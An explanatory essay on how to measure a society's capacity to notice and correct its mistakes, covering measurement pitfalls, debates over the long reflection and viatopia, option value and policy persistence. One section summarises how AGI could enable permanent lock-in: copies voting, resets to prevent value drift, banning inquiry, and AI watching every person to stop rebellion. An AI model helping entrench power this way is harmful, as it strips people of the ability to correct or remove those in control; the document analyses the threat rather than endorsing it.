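# Indicators of a civilization's capacity to notice and correct its mistakes

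## What it means for a society to notice and correct its mistakes

Correctability is a society's ability to notice its mistakes, acknowledge them openly, act on them and undo them. It matters most to writers who doubt that any generation has got its values right. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) argues that a society which may be doing serious wrong without knowing it needs a way to recognise the wrong and enough flexibility to stop. William MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) asks for similar abilities in a "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is.

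Nobody can directly observe a society's ability to notice and correct its mistakes, so researchers track it through indicators, which are things they can observe. Examples include laws that protect critics, audit reports, retracted papers, and survey respondents who admit that they keep their opinions to themselves.

### Five steps

A successful correction requires five things: someone detects the error, someone reports it, people with the power to change the decision hear the report, they act, and they can still undo what they decided.

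The geographer Jared Diamond's *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003) set out an earlier sequence of four kinds of failure. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, perceive it but not try to solve it, or try and fail. Diamond's sequence starts further back, with foresight, but has no separate place for speaking and being heard. Because it treats the group as a single perceiver, it leaves out the very common case in which a junior engineer knows about the problem and the minister does not.

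A society can fail to detect a problem through no fault of its own. Diamond gives the example of soil in parts of Australia and the American Southwest, where rain had already washed out most of the nutrients. Farmers could not have seen this, because only modern chemical analysis can measure the nutrients. Knowledge can also exist without leading to any change. Williams imagines a philosopher who knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who knows how to make a net that spares them. The dolphins don't benefit until these people combine what they know and it reaches the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them.

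Correcting a mistake takes money as well as will. A country that turned against meat would have to retrain slaughterhouse workers and replant fields, and a very poor one might not be able to afford it. Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. The United States wrote its ban on alcohol into the Constitution in 1919, so a later majority that had lived under Prohibition and disliked it could not repeal it without the supermajority needed for a new amendment. Williams calls entrenching a ban in this way hubris. Keeping a choice open until more is known also has its own value, which economists call option value.

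The available indicators fall into five families, and each family bears mainly on one or two of the steps.

| Step | Family of indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the error | Free inquiry; diversity of views | Expert ratings of academic freedom; measures of how alike people's ideas have become |
| Someone says so | Dissent and exit | Survey estimates of how many people hide their opinions |
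| People with power hear it | Dissent and exit; institutional error correction | Whether auditors report to parliament and in public |
| They act | Institutional error correction | The share of an inquiry's recommendations that a government carries out |
| They can still undo the decision | Reversibility | How long laws last, and how large a majority it takes to repeal them |

"Exit" here means leaving a country, an employer or a party, which can alert the people in charge to a problem when complaints have not. Diversity of views is included alongside free inquiry because people who share all their assumptions tend to overlook the same things, however free they are to investigate.

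### Why an average can mislead

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that an error is corrected is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a society that does fairly well at every step still corrects only about a third of its errors. If the probability for one step falls to 0.1, say because critics go to prison, and the other four stay the same, the chance drops to 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 4%.

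An index that averaged the five numbers would fall only from 0.80 to 0.66. A society with 0.66 at every step would have the same average but would correct about 13% of its errors, three times as many. The average is also a bad guide to reform. In the society that jails its critics, raising one of the strong steps from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the average as much as raising the weak step from 0.1 to 0.2. But the first change raises the correction rate from 4.1% to 4.6%, while the second doubles it to 8.2%.

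Williams uses the same arithmetic to argue that some large moral error is likely. If we are 95% sure of each of 15 independent propositions, such as that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe or that our treatment of the world's poor is not, we should be only about 46% sure that all 15 are true. He admits that the propositions are not independent, since some errors exclude each other. For example, a country cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

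Treating the five steps as independent is also a simplification. People who expect to be ignored stop speaking, and a government that punishes critics has reasons to close its archives too. Suppose that half of all errors embarrass nobody important, and every step always succeeds for them. The other half embarrass the powerful, and each step succeeds for them with probability 0.6. Averaged over both kinds, each step still succeeds with probability 0.8. The society now corrects 54% of its errors, compared with 33% if the steps were independent, but it corrects only 8% of the embarrassing ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on which errors do the most damage.

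The illustration also allows only one attempt to correct each error, but real critics try again. If people could repeat the first four steps, five independent attempts would raise the chance of correction to about 74%. No number of attempts could raise it above 80%, though, because the fifth step depends on whether the decision can be undone, and trying again doesn't change that.

There appears to be no established single index of correctability. The closest are self-published proposals such as the "Civilisation Diagnostic Index" in eduKateSG's *How to Measure Civilisation Health*. Anyone building such an index would have to decide how to combine the steps, and a plain average would be a poor choice.

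### Validity, and the law against the practice

Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what people say it measures. It differs from reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree. Indices of Social Development's *Why use so many variables rather than selecting a few 'key' indicators?* points out that an indicator can be measured very reliably and still only partly match the hidden quantity. For example, the number of newspapers in a country is a reliable measure because two careful people will get the same count. But that count is nearly useless as an indicator of open criticism if one family owns all the papers.

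Much of the trouble with political indicators comes from the gap between what the law says (de jure) and what happens in practice (de facto). *The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) measures this gap for 14 constitutional rules, including free speech and judicial independence, in 175 countries between 1900 and 2020. Its data on the law come from a project in which two coders independently read each constitution. Its data on practice come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an expert-coded index that uses a statistical model to combine ratings from over 3,500 country experts. A country scores 1 on a rule if its constitution makes the promise and the government keeps it, 0 if the government breaks it, and 0.5 if the constitution makes no promise, whatever the government does.

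The database is a sensible measure of whether governments keep their constitutional promises, which is what Gutmann and colleagues built it for, but it would be a poor measure of how safe it is to disagree. A country that jails its critics gets 0 if it promised free speech and 0.5 if it never did, though the critics are no safer in the second case.

Expert ratings have a validity problem when the question is vague. V-Dem, for example, asks experts to rate on a five-point scale whether members of the executive respect the constitution, but Gutmann and colleagues note that nobody knows what criteria the experts apply. The ratings even cover Algeria before 1962 and Afghanistan before 1919, when neither country was independent or had a national constitution.

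### Inputs, activity and outcomes

Indicators also differ in how directly they measure correction. Some measure inputs, the rights and offices that make correction possible, such as a free-speech clause or an audit office. Others measure activity, or how people use those rights and offices, such as by publishing criticism or filing reports. The most direct indicators measure outcomes, the errors that people have found and fixed.

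*Human Rights Indicators*, a 2012 guide from the United Nations human rights office, similarly divides indicators into structural, process and outcome types. For freedom from torture, the structural indicator is the date a code of conduct for police and prison staff took effect. The process indicator is the proportion of custodial staff formally investigated for abuse. The outcome indicator is the number of reported cases of torture.

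The main difficulty in measuring this capacity is that a rise in reported errors can mean either that there are more errors or that people have become better at finding them and less afraid to report them. For example, a state where prisoners are afraid to complain will report very little torture, even if torture is common.

The best-known demonstration comes from hospitals. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes how the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared rates of detected errors in eight hospital units, some with punitive managers and some with supportive ones. She had expected good teamwork to go with fewer medication errors. But the better-led units had higher rates, and the pattern was slightly stronger after adjustment for how ill their patients were. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error data nor the team survey, then watched each unit for a couple of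 days and found that nurses' willingness to talk about mistakes varied greatly between units. The most likely explanation was that good teams hid fewer errors, not that they made more. Eight units is a small sample, but it shows that ranking units by reported errors could put the most honest ones at the bottom.

Countries can also appear more capable than they are. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, so it consists largely of inputs. COVID-19 made it possible to compare those scores with outcomes. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared this index and a similar World Health Organization score with deaths per million in the first months of the pandemic. The correlations were weak (0.31 and 0.37) and positive, meaning that countries rated as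 better prepared had, if anything, more deaths per million. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a stronger positive correlation, 0.52, in the major EU countries and Britain early in the pandemic.

Part of the explanation is that prepared countries count their dead better. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided each country's reported deaths by modellers' estimates of the true number. By the end of 2021, the reported share was about 75% in the high-income region and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a death count about 11% more complete. When the researchers used estimated deaths instead of reported deaths and adjusted for the age of each population, the relationship reversed. A 10% higher score was then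 associated with a death rate about 16% lower over the first 100 days and 10% lower over the first 300, although the 300-day result was of borderline statistical significance.

The estimated totals come from a model, and Ledesma and colleagues ask for more direct measurement. Incomplete counting may also not be the full explanation. In the European countries Goldschmidt studied, the correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reached −0.55 by July 2021, so any assessment of the index depended a good deal on its timing.

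The observer on the ward and the estimate of total deaths made it possible to interpret the reported figures, because neither depended on anyone's willingness or ability to report. Without a second source of this kind, a count of reported errors is very hard to interpret.

### Factual and moral mistakes

Some mistakes are about facts, and events can expose them, though sometimes too late to help. A government that overestimates the harvest, for example, will find out when the grain runs short.

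Moral mistakes have no agreed test. No event comparable to a grain shortage would have proved to a slaveholder that slavery was wrong. Scientists nearly agree on questions such as evolution, even if much of the public disagrees with them, but Williams observes that even experts lack a consensus on moral theory. He does not think this makes moral errors worse than factual ones. For Williams, a man who supports genocide because he believes it is a just punishment and a man who supports it because he believes in a nonexistent conspiracy are taking part in the same catastrophe. Many real errors are both moral and factual. For example, the fishermen's use of nets that kill dolphins is wrong only if killing conscious animals is wrong and dolphins are conscious.

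Williams writes for readers who accept that there are moral truths that a society can get wrong. A relativist does not accept this, but could still agree that societies make mistakes in a narrower sense, because people sometimes conclude that their society broke standards it already claimed to hold.

Corrections of moral errors are harder to count than corrections of factual ones, because people first have to agree that something was an error, and on moral questions they often agree only long afterwards, if at all. A change in moral opinion is not by itself a correction, because opinion can also change for the worse. Indicators of moral correction therefore have to rely mostly on inputs and activity, such as whether people may argue that an accepted practice is wrong, whether lawmakers hear the argument, and whether the law could change if enough people were persuaded. A society that is good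 at fixing its factual errors may not be good at fixing its moral ones. For example, a government could run excellent air-accident investigations while imprisoning anyone who questioned its ideology.

### Lock-in and transformative AI

Lock-in is a state in which some values, beliefs or institutions dominate and are very difficult or impossible to change. The US Congress deliberately attempted it in 1861 when it passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred later amendments on the subject. The states never ratified it. Williams thinks even its supporters should have seen the danger, since they might have been wrong.

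The Corwin Amendment targeted the last of the five steps. Lock-in can also begin at the first step, when people become too sure of a belief to look for errors in it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in more narrowly, as the entrenchment of confident false beliefs across a population through feedback loops, and studies how conversations between people and AI language models might cause it.

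Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that ideas about human needs and values have repeatedly shifted with technology and growth, and will almost certainly shift again after a change this large, so values that look right beforehand may need revising. Transformative AI could also make revision harder. A regime today can never be certain that its soldiers and officials will stay loyal, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that it could be far more certain of AI systems.

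## Arguments for keeping the long-term future open to correction

The case for keeping a society open to correction is much older than AI. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility.

### Mill, Popper and Anderson

People who suppress an opinion believe it is false, but they could be wrong. When they stop others from hearing it, they decide the question for everyone and treat their feeling of certainty as proof.

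Mill argues that a government can reasonably act on an opinion that has survived open criticism, but loses its reason for confidence if it bans the criticism. He is responding to the objection that governments should be able to ban doctrines they honestly believe are dangerous, just as they tax and wage war based on opinions that may be mistaken. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, and nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. Mill answers that relying on an opinion because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop people from trying.

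There is no agreed test for moral mistakes, and Mill does not supply one. But he gives a reason to trust some beliefs more than others, which is that people have had every chance to attack them. He thinks experience is not enough, because people need discussion to work out what it shows. He thinks wisdom and good intentions are not enough either. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed that their religion would break up society. Mill thought Marcus Aurelius had better grounds than almost any other ruler to consider himself the most enlightened man of his time.

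Free discussion alone does not remove a bad government. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper urged political theorists to stop asking who should rule and to ask how institutions could keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. He distinguished democracies, where people can remove their government without bloodshed, usually by voting, from tyrannies, where they need a successful revolution.

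Karl Popper opposed "utopian engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He favoured "piecemeal engineering", changing one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance, to relieve the worst existing evils. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. The government also needs so much power to carry out its plan that it will probably suppress the complaints that would show it the plan was failing. A failed change to one institution does less damage and is easier to reverse.

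In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how democracies find out what works. One possible answer is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a majority vote to correct a prejudice that most people share.

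Anderson prefers a model from the American philosopher John Dewey, in which a policy is an experiment. Discussion before the vote brings together what different people know, and the government learns from later elections and protests how the policy has turned out. In Condorcet's model, by contrast, people vote once and need never learn the result. Her case study is community forestry groups in South Asia, which learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation. Women in such villages gather much of the firewood, so they are often the first to know that a rule about gathering it is failing.

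Many democratic theorists dislike this kind of argument. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, describes a broad coalition of critics, including followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls who want to keep politics separate from the pursuit of truth. But they are disputing what justifies democracy. Someone who values elections purely because they treat people as equals can still agree that elections help a government find its errors.

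### Viatopia

Mill, Popper and Anderson all assume that people will get another chance to correct their mistakes. MacAskill's *Viatopia* essay for Forethought is about a period in which they might not. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, to force people to make decisions that could set the course of the future indefinitely.

MacAskill rejects utopianism for a reason Popper would have recognised. Since Plato's *Republic*, people have designed perfect societies that later generations found appalling, and he sees no reason to think our designs would fare better. But he also finds Popper's alternative, piecemeal reform, insufficient, because a society facing many huge problems at once needs some way to rank them. It would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow down and invest in wisdom and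 security. Piecemeal reform also relies on trial and error, which doesn't work for decisions that nobody can reverse.

MacAskill instead proposes aiming for a good intermediate position, much as people lost in the wilderness might climb to higher ground before choosing a route. He adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. "Societal primary goods" would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His provisional list is material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. A rich, peaceful and technologically advanced dictatorship could have nearly all of these, so they are poor evidence that a society can correct its mistakes.

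He also lists conditions that would help a society steer, and these are much closer to correctability. He wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should win out over time, and decision-making procedures should help people achieve what they value. These arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

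Keeping many futures possible conflicts with this kind of stability. A society that makes its arrangements hard to overturn gives up some of its options and makes any mistakes in those arrangements hard to correct. MacAskill had already acknowledged this problem in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. The economist Robin Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), quotes him on the "lock-in paradox", the idea that people may need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

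One way to reduce the conflict is to make procedures permanent and leave outcomes open. A constitution could guarantee elections and free speech forever, for example, while allowing every other law to change. But procedures can be wrong too. Electoral rules made permanent in 1850 would almost certainly have excluded women from voting. The protected procedures would therefore need some way to be amended, which someone could use to destroy them.

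Openness to correction also depends on which institutions protect it. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticises MacAskill's book for neglecting the practices and institutions that keep a plurality of values alive. *Viatopia* only partly answers this criticism, because its steering conditions are aims, and it leaves the institutions that would achieve them to later essays.

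### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for a viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea. In one interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. In another, he suggested a million years, which would be only 0.1% of a billion-year future.

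MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an AI system to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI systems to offer arguments and people to make the judgments, at least to begin with.

More time to reflect may not help people who reason badly. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that humans are bad at philosophy, overconfident about their ability, easy to manipulate and strongly motivated by status. They could go astray early in the reflection, or end it too soon because they felt sure of the answer. Ord replied in the comments that he saw Dai's proposal and his own as parts of the same thing. He is optimistic because people have made dramatic moral progress over the last three thousand years, often when very few had the freedom to think about such questions. He would remove the traps in which humanity could get permanently stuck and let the messy process continue,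 ideally for thousands of years. His argument depends on the past being a good guide and on people recognising the traps in time.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks people overrate the option value of ensuring that humanity survives to reflect. If wise people who are willing to change course end up in control, humanity will already have avoided most of the bad futures. In the worst cases, something goes wrong by accident and such people never gain control. Gloor was writing about moral views that prioritize preventing bad outcomes, but his point applies more widely. A society that cannot use its options well gains little from keeping them open, so survival alone is a poor indicator of whether it can correct its mistakes.

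### How AI could make lock-in feasible

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that lock-in could last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

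The institution would have to preserve its goals. Written text is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. An institution with AGI could store whole minds that understood its goals in detail and consult them whenever an unfamiliar question arose. It could also keep many copies and correct any that differed from the majority. If each copy of a yes-or-no answer has an independent 1% chance of flipping, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases with three copies, and about once in 100,000 with five. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but here the majority is used to restore the original answer, not to find a better one.

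The institution would then have to carry out its goals faithfully. Finnveden and colleagues think that developers could eventually make AI systems more dependable than people by testing them in simulated crises and inspecting their internal computations. An AI system's values might still drift as it learned. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and have several copies vote on important decisions. It could treat signs of doubt about its founding principles as a fault to repair. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophical inquiry altogether, which could let even incoherent values survive because nobody would be allowed to notice the problem.

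Finally, the institution would have to prevent disruption. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has overwhelming military and economic power. Backups around the world would protect it from local disasters, and energy sources that don't depend on sunlight would let it survive the dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano. To stop rebels, it could in principle have an AI system watch each person. They note that in 2022 people could already rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain for about $10 an hour.

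Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure that an institution could rule out every source of drift. Hanson is more sceptical, because firms, cities and nations can outlive their members but their values change greatly, and software that never dies still becomes outdated and stops working well. His human examples are not decisive, since those organisations depend on successive generations of people. The software example is harder to dismiss, because software usually fails when the world around it changes. An institution could avoid that problem by stopping the world from changing, but it would have to give up much growth and knowledge.

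### What ended regimes in the past

No regime has lasted close to a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the forces that ended past regimes may not operate in the future.

| Force | Historical example | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
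| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the course of the communist Soviet Union and China | AI systems need not age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A sufficiently dominant power could stay ahead of any rival, whatever people invented |
| Rebellion | Soldiers have launched coups, or declined to stop them | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |

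The evidence is mixed on how much ageing limits a dictator's rule. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. That figure reflects a world in which coups and invasions also remove dictators. Without those threats, ending ageing would extend a dictator's rule by much more.

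Foreign countries can also change a regime without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Officials of a world government would have no such comparison.

This creates a problem for indicators of correctability, because researchers have tested them only on societies where these forces operate. In the past, a country without a free press or fair elections could still change course when its leader died or its army mutinied. A low score for freedom of criticism therefore often described a temporary condition, but that condition could become permanent if AI removed the other routes to change.

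High scores could also mislead. A government may tolerate criticism partly because it depends on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. If AI systems took over their jobs, the laws and expert ratings might stay the same for years after this reason for tolerance had disappeared. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government that nobody could overthrow might still let people change it by voting. Elections would then matter more than they do now, because people would have no other way to remove the government.

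### Hanson's attack on the long reflection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that the long reflection, a plan to prevent lock-in, could itself cause lock-in. He argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, and would amount to a world government. People would grow used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it might continue forever. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes longer excerpts.

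In his 2022 review, Hanson argued that any power strong enough to protect worldwide deliberation, or to limit competition between nations, could impose its own values permanently. He also doubted that expert deliberation had done much to change values so far.

In his 2026 comments, Ord says Hanson is attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable. This answers Hanson's complaint about ordinary change, but only part of his complaint about power. Even a narrow ban would need worldwide enforcement for a very long time. People would face Popper's problem on a global scale, because they would need a way to remove the enforcers without violence, and no foreign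 country could help if it failed.

### Making some protections permanent

Some arrangements seem too important to leave open to change. Few people would want a future majority to be free to bring back slavery, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably want to make some basic human rights last for a very long time. A ban on slavery also protects a society's ability to correct its mistakes. Enslaved people cannot vote, leave or safely complain, so a society that permits slavery silences the people who know most about what is wrong with it.

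Making a rule permanent is risky because people have felt sure of rules that now look terrible. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests tying the future to the values of humanity as of 2026, then concedes that earlier civilisations would have used the same method to lock in the obedience of wives to their husbands. Even a good rule can contain a bad detail. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 but made an exception for punishment for crime. If Congress and the states had made its text unalterable, the exception would have become permanent too.

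Mill objected to preventing others from hearing the opposite case, not to being certain or acting on that certainty. His argument suggests a compromise in which a society forbids slavery but allows people to criticise the wording of the ban, its exceptions or even the ban itself. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They warn that building such an institution might require some of the same methods as locking in a particular ideology. The case for permanence is strongest for rules that protect people's ability to object, since without them people may be unable to correct the other rules.

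### Openness and worse values

Keeping the future open does not ensure that better values will prevail. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Digital minds that could copy and modify themselves might compete in the same way and lose any goals that did not help them win.

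Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a military advantage for defenders so large that communities could ignore their competitors. If at least one of these is necessary to prevent it, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that none of them arises. Suppose, for illustration, that a world government has a 50% chance of arising, coordination has a 50% chance if there is no world government, and defensive advantage has a 50% chance if there is neither. The chance of an evolutionary future would then be at least 12.5%.

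Hanson replies that central control would probably make values converge much faster than competition would. He suspects that many people who want to limit competition really want to lock in the values they already hold. Such lock-in is a serious risk under a world government but a smaller one under defensive advantage, which could protect many different communities without putting anyone in charge of them all.

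A society can stay open to persuasion while defending itself against conquest. In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill argues that societies improve their moral views mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and that faster growth or higher fertility does not make a society morally better. Mill would have seen the need for defence, since he called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. But persuasion can go wrong too, because people also adopt ideas that are enjoyable to believe or that win them status.

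### The cost of delay

Delay might make people worse at finding the truth. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that war, commerce and practical problems punish people who misunderstand the world. Without growth, people would also have less to gain from working together and more to gain from fighting over what already existed. They would use moral arguments to win those fights. The post's example is Japan, which apparently made no great intellectual advance during its centuries of isolation.

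The post considers a harsh version of the long reflection, with little or no economic growth, but acknowledges that supporters of the idea may not intend this. Ord's version would allow most research and growth to continue, and MacAskill's viatopia would include abundance and advanced technology. Both could preserve much of the practical feedback that the post argues is valuable. It is less clear that practical success teaches people about morality, since a slave plantation could be very profitable.

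Even a narrow delay could seriously harm people alive now. In the forum discussion of Hanson's attack, one commenter doubts that any society would fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for thousands of years, any treatment that let people live past 120. Waiting to settle other galaxies would hardly affect people alive today, but if an AI system that could cure their diseases were postponed, some of them might die, and no later generation could undo that loss either.

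## Reversibility: the value of waiting and how long decisions last

Both delay and hasty decisions that nobody can undo can lead to deaths. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in one paper, and Claude Henry, in another, worked out how to compare these risks. They showed that when people cannot reverse a choice and will know more later, the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits favours acting too soon.

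Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing a wilderness. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that leaves the forests standing can still build the road next year, but if it builds the road, it can't get the old forests back.

### A worked example

Suppose a project is equally likely to turn out to be worth +100 or −80. Building it now has an expected value of +10, so a planner who compares building now with never building will build. But suppose that waiting one period would reveal the outcome and reduce the gain from 100 to 90. The planner could then wait and build only if the outcome would be good.

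| Choice | If the project is good | If it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, with no way back | 100 | −80 | 10 |
| Wait, then build only if it is good | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Build now, and undo it at cost c if it is bad | 100 | −c | 50 − c/2 |

Waiting is worth 45, more than four times as much as building now. In the last row, the planner builds now, finds out the truth before any harm occurs, and can pay c to undo the project. In that case, building now beats waiting only if c is below 10. Building now is worth 48 if undoing the project costs 4, but only 30 if it costs 40.

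The planner's mistake is to leave out the option of building later with better information. Using expected values is not the problem, since 45 is an expected value too.

Economists measure what the planner overlooks in two ways. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting is worth 45 in this example, but waiting and then building without any new information would be worth 5, so the quasi-option value is 45 − 5 = 40. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's "option value" is the whole advantage of waiting over building now, which is 45 − 10 = 35. The two values differ by 5, the expected cost of the delay. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related.

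### What the example assumes

In this example, the planner is certain to learn the answer. Waiting would still be better if the chance of learning it were anything above one in eight, provided the planner built anyway when no news came. The news could also be unreliable, but a forecast that was right 59% of the time would be just good enough to justify waiting. On moral questions, a society could wait a long time without learning anything.

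The planner can also learn without building, but people find out how many policies work only by trying them. If that were true of this project, waiting would be worth 5, and building now would be better no matter how much it cost to undo. Being able to undo the project cheaply would still raise its value from 10 to as much as 50. This is one reason to try a reform in one town before extending it to the whole country.

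In the example, waiting is reversible because the planner can always build later. If the opportunity might disappear, waiting would be better only if the chance of losing it was below about 78%. Building now would also be better if delay destroyed more than 80 of the 100 in benefits, for example because patients died before a treatment arrived. Sometimes both choices are hard to reverse. A country that delays cutting a long-lived pollutant cannot easily remove what has built up, but one that cuts early may spend money on equipment it can't use for anything else.

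Finally, the planner builds either the whole project or none of it. The result doesn't always hold when the planner must decide how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### Policies decided by close votes

The example treats c as known, but nobody knows in advance how hard a law will be to undo. Researchers can instead look at how often people undo laws and how long it takes.

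In a study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the Stanford economist Zach Freitas-Groff followed more than 800 US state policies decided by close referendums since 1900. He compared measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is about as popular as one that gets 49.5%, so if the two groups differ decades later, the likely reason is the result of the vote.

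A century after a close referendum, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the failed policies became law in the first few years or decades after the vote, but then the gap mostly stopped narrowing. If passing a referendum never makes a policy less likely to exist later, nearly 40% of the policies would be in force today whatever the result of the vote, and just over 20% would not be in force either way. For the other 40% or so, the law today depends on how a small number of people voted a hundred years ago.

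Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because few people think about them after the burst of interest around the referendum. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds once a policy was in place, or that policies built up their own support. Policies that had received more news coverage before the campaign persisted less. But important policies persisted about as much as minor ones, so triviality does not seem to explain their persistence.

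Voters and legislators had the power to change most of these policies. The main obstacle seems to have been that they didn't notice the policies.

The result may not be a good measure of mistakes. Voters were almost evenly divided on these questions, so either outcome would have satisfied about half of them. A policy that lasted a century against the wishes of a large majority would be more worrying. Freitas-Groff may also have missed cases where a state rejected one policy but later adopted a different one with the same purpose. He found that failed proposals in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

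People try again after a defeat. Gill and Lang's *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (2023) used the same method to study local referendums on land conservation. Places where a referendum narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, and to pass about 0.28 more, than places where one narrowly passed. Later victories therefore made up for only about a quarter of the defeats.

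### How long constitutions last

National constitutions have mostly been short-lived. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 and formally suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they report that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years.

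An obscure state law that barely passed therefore looks much more durable than the typical constitution. The comparison is rough, because American states have been far more stable than most of the countries in the constitutional data. But it suggests that people can forget a minor law and leave it in place for a century, while an ambitious president has a strong reason to try to remove a term limit.

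Short-lived constitutions are not evidence that a country is correcting its mistakes. By 2007 the Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions, more than any other country, and its governments had been authoritarian for most of that time. When Chile returned to democracy, it kept the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship had introduced in 1980, but amended it heavily.

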